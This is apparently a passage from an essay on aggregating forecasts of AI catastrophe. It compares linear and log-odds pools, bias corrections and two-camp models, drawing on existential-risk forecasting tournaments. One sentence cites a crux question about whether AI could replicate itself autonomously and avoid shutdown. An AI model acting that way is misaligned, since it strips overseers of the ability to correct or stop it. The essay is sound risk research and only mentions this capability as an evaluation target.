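The linear pool is practically half the concerned experts' figure, whatever the sceptics answer. The log-odds pool varies by a factor of about 100 across the range of answers the sceptics might give, and few people can say why they chose one number in that range rather than another.

### When to take an extreme forecast at face value

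A tiny probability should get full weight if the forecaster has a way to tell it from one ten times larger. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from natural causes by 2100 at 0.0043%. Asteroid impacts and huge eruptions have left a geological record, so someone who has studied it may have good grounds for a number that small. A short deadline can also help. In 2022 the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, and they could point to how much would have to happen in eight years.

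There is no record of how often species survive building machines more capable than themselves, so a forecast of 0.12% by 2100 rests on arguments and implies great confidence in them. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20% if the concerned experts' view of AI were right. A sceptic who says 0.12% must then give that view less than a 0.6% chance of being right, since 0.6% of 20% is already 0.12%. A forecast of 20% doesn't require similar confidence, because someone can make it and still think the sceptics are fairly likely to be right.

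This is a good argument for the linear pool, at least for a reader who can't tell which camp is right. But if a tenth of forecasters give some bizarre disaster a 50% chance, the linear pool is at least 5%, however good everyone else's reasons for dismissing it. High numbers can be careless too, since some people who answer 50% may only mean that they have no idea. Taking each group's median before pooling removes the influence of a few careless answers in either direction.

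One result from the tournament hints that the low forecasts deserve more weight. Participants also predicted each other's forecasts, and those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth, Hadshar reports a median probability of extinction from AI of 0.088% for 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for five experts. However, superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another, so their scores may reflect familiarity more than judgement.

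### Why the geopolitical correction doesn't carry over

Suppose an analyst treats AI experts as underconfident and borrows a bias factor from the geopolitical tournament. A factor of 0.7 is milder than the ones implied by Baron and colleagues' multipliers. The correction divides the pooled log-odds by 0.7:

pooled 5%: log-odds of −2.94

corrected: −2.94 / 0.7 = −4.21, or 1.5%

The same factor turns 3% into 0.7% and 0.38% into 0.035%, which widens the gap between superforecasters and experts from 8-fold to 20-fold. It also raises LEAP's 62% for a major harm event to 67%. An analyst who applied it to every forecast would report a higher probability of a major harm event and a much lower probability of catastrophe, with no new evidence about either.

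Nothing in the AI data supports a factor of 0.7. No question about extinction or permanent collapse has resolved, and the errors on short-run AI questions mostly came from underestimating progress rather than from underconfidence.

The tournament data can't show that the correction works on tiny probabilities either, because no forecast below 1% entered the model. Satopää and colleagues replaced zeros with 1%, and mention other researchers who used 2% or discarded any forecast below 0.1%. The sceptics' 0.12% for AI catastrophe, written as a probability to two decimal places, would round to 0.00 and then be replaced with 1%. Its log-odds pool with 20% would then rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, or to 6.7% if zeros were replaced with 2%.

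Even a tournament that recorded smaller probabilities would need many more questions to check them. If forecasters gave each of 166 independent events a 1% chance and were right, there would still be a 19% chance that none happened. Researchers would need about 300 such events, with none happening, to conclude with reasonable confidence that the true rate was below 1%.

### One crowd belief, two camps

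The hierarchical model assumes a single crowd belief. Given 11 forecasts of 0.12% and 11 of 20%, with bias factors of 1, it would estimate that belief at 1.7% and treat each group's distance from it as noise, with a variance of about 7. That is three times the noise variance that Satopää and colleagues estimated for the eurozone bailout question.

Because the model treats the noise as independent, its 95% range for the crowd belief would be about 0.6% to 5%, which excludes every forecast in the example. Collecting more data would narrow the range around a value that nobody forecast. With 220 people in the same proportions, the range would be between 1.2% and 2.4%.

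Separate bias factors could make matters worse. Suppose all the concerned experts rated their expertise 5 and all the sceptics rated theirs 3. The concerned experts' log-odds are about a fifth of the sceptics', so on this question the model could account for the whole disagreement by treating the concerned experts as extremely timid and adjusting their 20% to 0.12%.

In the full model, the factors also have to fit the other questions, which might prevent this. Questions about other disasters wouldn't help much, though. When every question concerns an unlikely disaster, a timid forecaster and a pessimistic one give the same answers, because moving towards 50% and expecting more disasters both raise the number. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, people who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for biological and nuclear threats. Organisers could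 separate timid forecasters from pessimists by adding questions about unlikely good events, which timid forecasters would overrate and pessimists would underrate.

### Why the camps disagree

The adversarial collaboration gave the camps eight weeks to persuade each other. They read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned expert spent 31. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

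| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics' median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned experts' median | 25% | 20% |

The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points but only by 8% in log-odds. Even this overstates the effect of the discussion, because three of the six concerned experts who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public had started paying to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

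The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could replicate itself autonomously and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer should close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned expert, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that a single question is unlikely to do much more when people disagree this strongly, because if it could, they would already disagree less.

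Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive don't explain much of the disagreement about catastrophe. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned experts 88%, that by 2100 AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains. The two groups differ far more about what will happen afterwards. The concerned experts' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. A follow-up to the Persuasion Tournament found a similar pattern. When participants assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, superforecasters raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which still left a sixfold gap.

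The camps nearly agreed about the next 1,000 years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human well-being very low, and the concerned experts gave 40%. So much of their disagreement about 2100 seems to be about how quickly harm would come and how severe it would be. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and doubted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned experts started from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived.

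These findings weaken the case for the log-odds pool here. Neyman's defence of that pool assumes that people share a starting belief and have seen different evidence. After eight weeks the two camps had seen much the same evidence and still had different starting beliefs. Sharpening corrects for information that forecasters haven't shared, so there is little for it to correct here.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar stalemate in the larger tournament. Neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. People with the strongest concerns about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. Karger and colleagues think this pattern is consistent with people seeking confirming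 evidence when they run little risk of being embarrassed by events. Some participants blamed the format for the stalemate, complaining of slow comment threads and teammates who were mostly anonymous usernames.

Researchers in other fields don't always change their minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

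### Modelling the camps separately

A better model for these forecasts would give each camp its own belief:

log-odds of a forecast = belief of that person's camp + noise

pooled probability = w × concerned camp's probability + (1 − w) × sceptical camp's probability

Here w is the probability that the concerned camp is right. The forecasts can show what each camp believes and how much its members differ, but they contain no information about w. The even split of 11 and 11 was the organisers' choice, so it is no reason to set w at 50%. A report could leave the choice to its readers:

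| w | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% |
| 25% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 10.1% |
| 75% | 15.0% |

Tracking the camps separately would also prevent a false alarm when the panel's membership changes. If the concerned share of a panel rises from 40% to 60% and nobody changes their mind, the log-odds pool rises from 1.0% to 2.9% and the linear pool from 8% to 12%, but the median in each camp stays the same.

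Dividing respondents into two camps may still be too simple for most surveys. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited people because they disagreed with each other, which left out anyone in the middle, and members of the same camp disagreed about which dangers were most likely. For a broad survey of AI researchers, reporting the full distribution of answers would be safer than dividing the researchers into camps they might not recognise.

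Some analysts would avoid a single probability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness. Its example is a die on which one face certainly has a star and three others might. The "belief" in a star is 1/6, the share of faces known to have one, and its "plausibility" is 4/6, the share that could. Unlike a pooled 10%, a range like this shows how much is unknown. But the camps' 0.12% and 20% are medians, and the truth could lie outside them. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention must also still choose how to act on a wide range.

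Some decisions may not depend on the pooled number. In surveys before and after the Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts divided an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 extra researchers among several threats to humanity. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share each time, although their median forecasts for extinction differed by a factor of eight.
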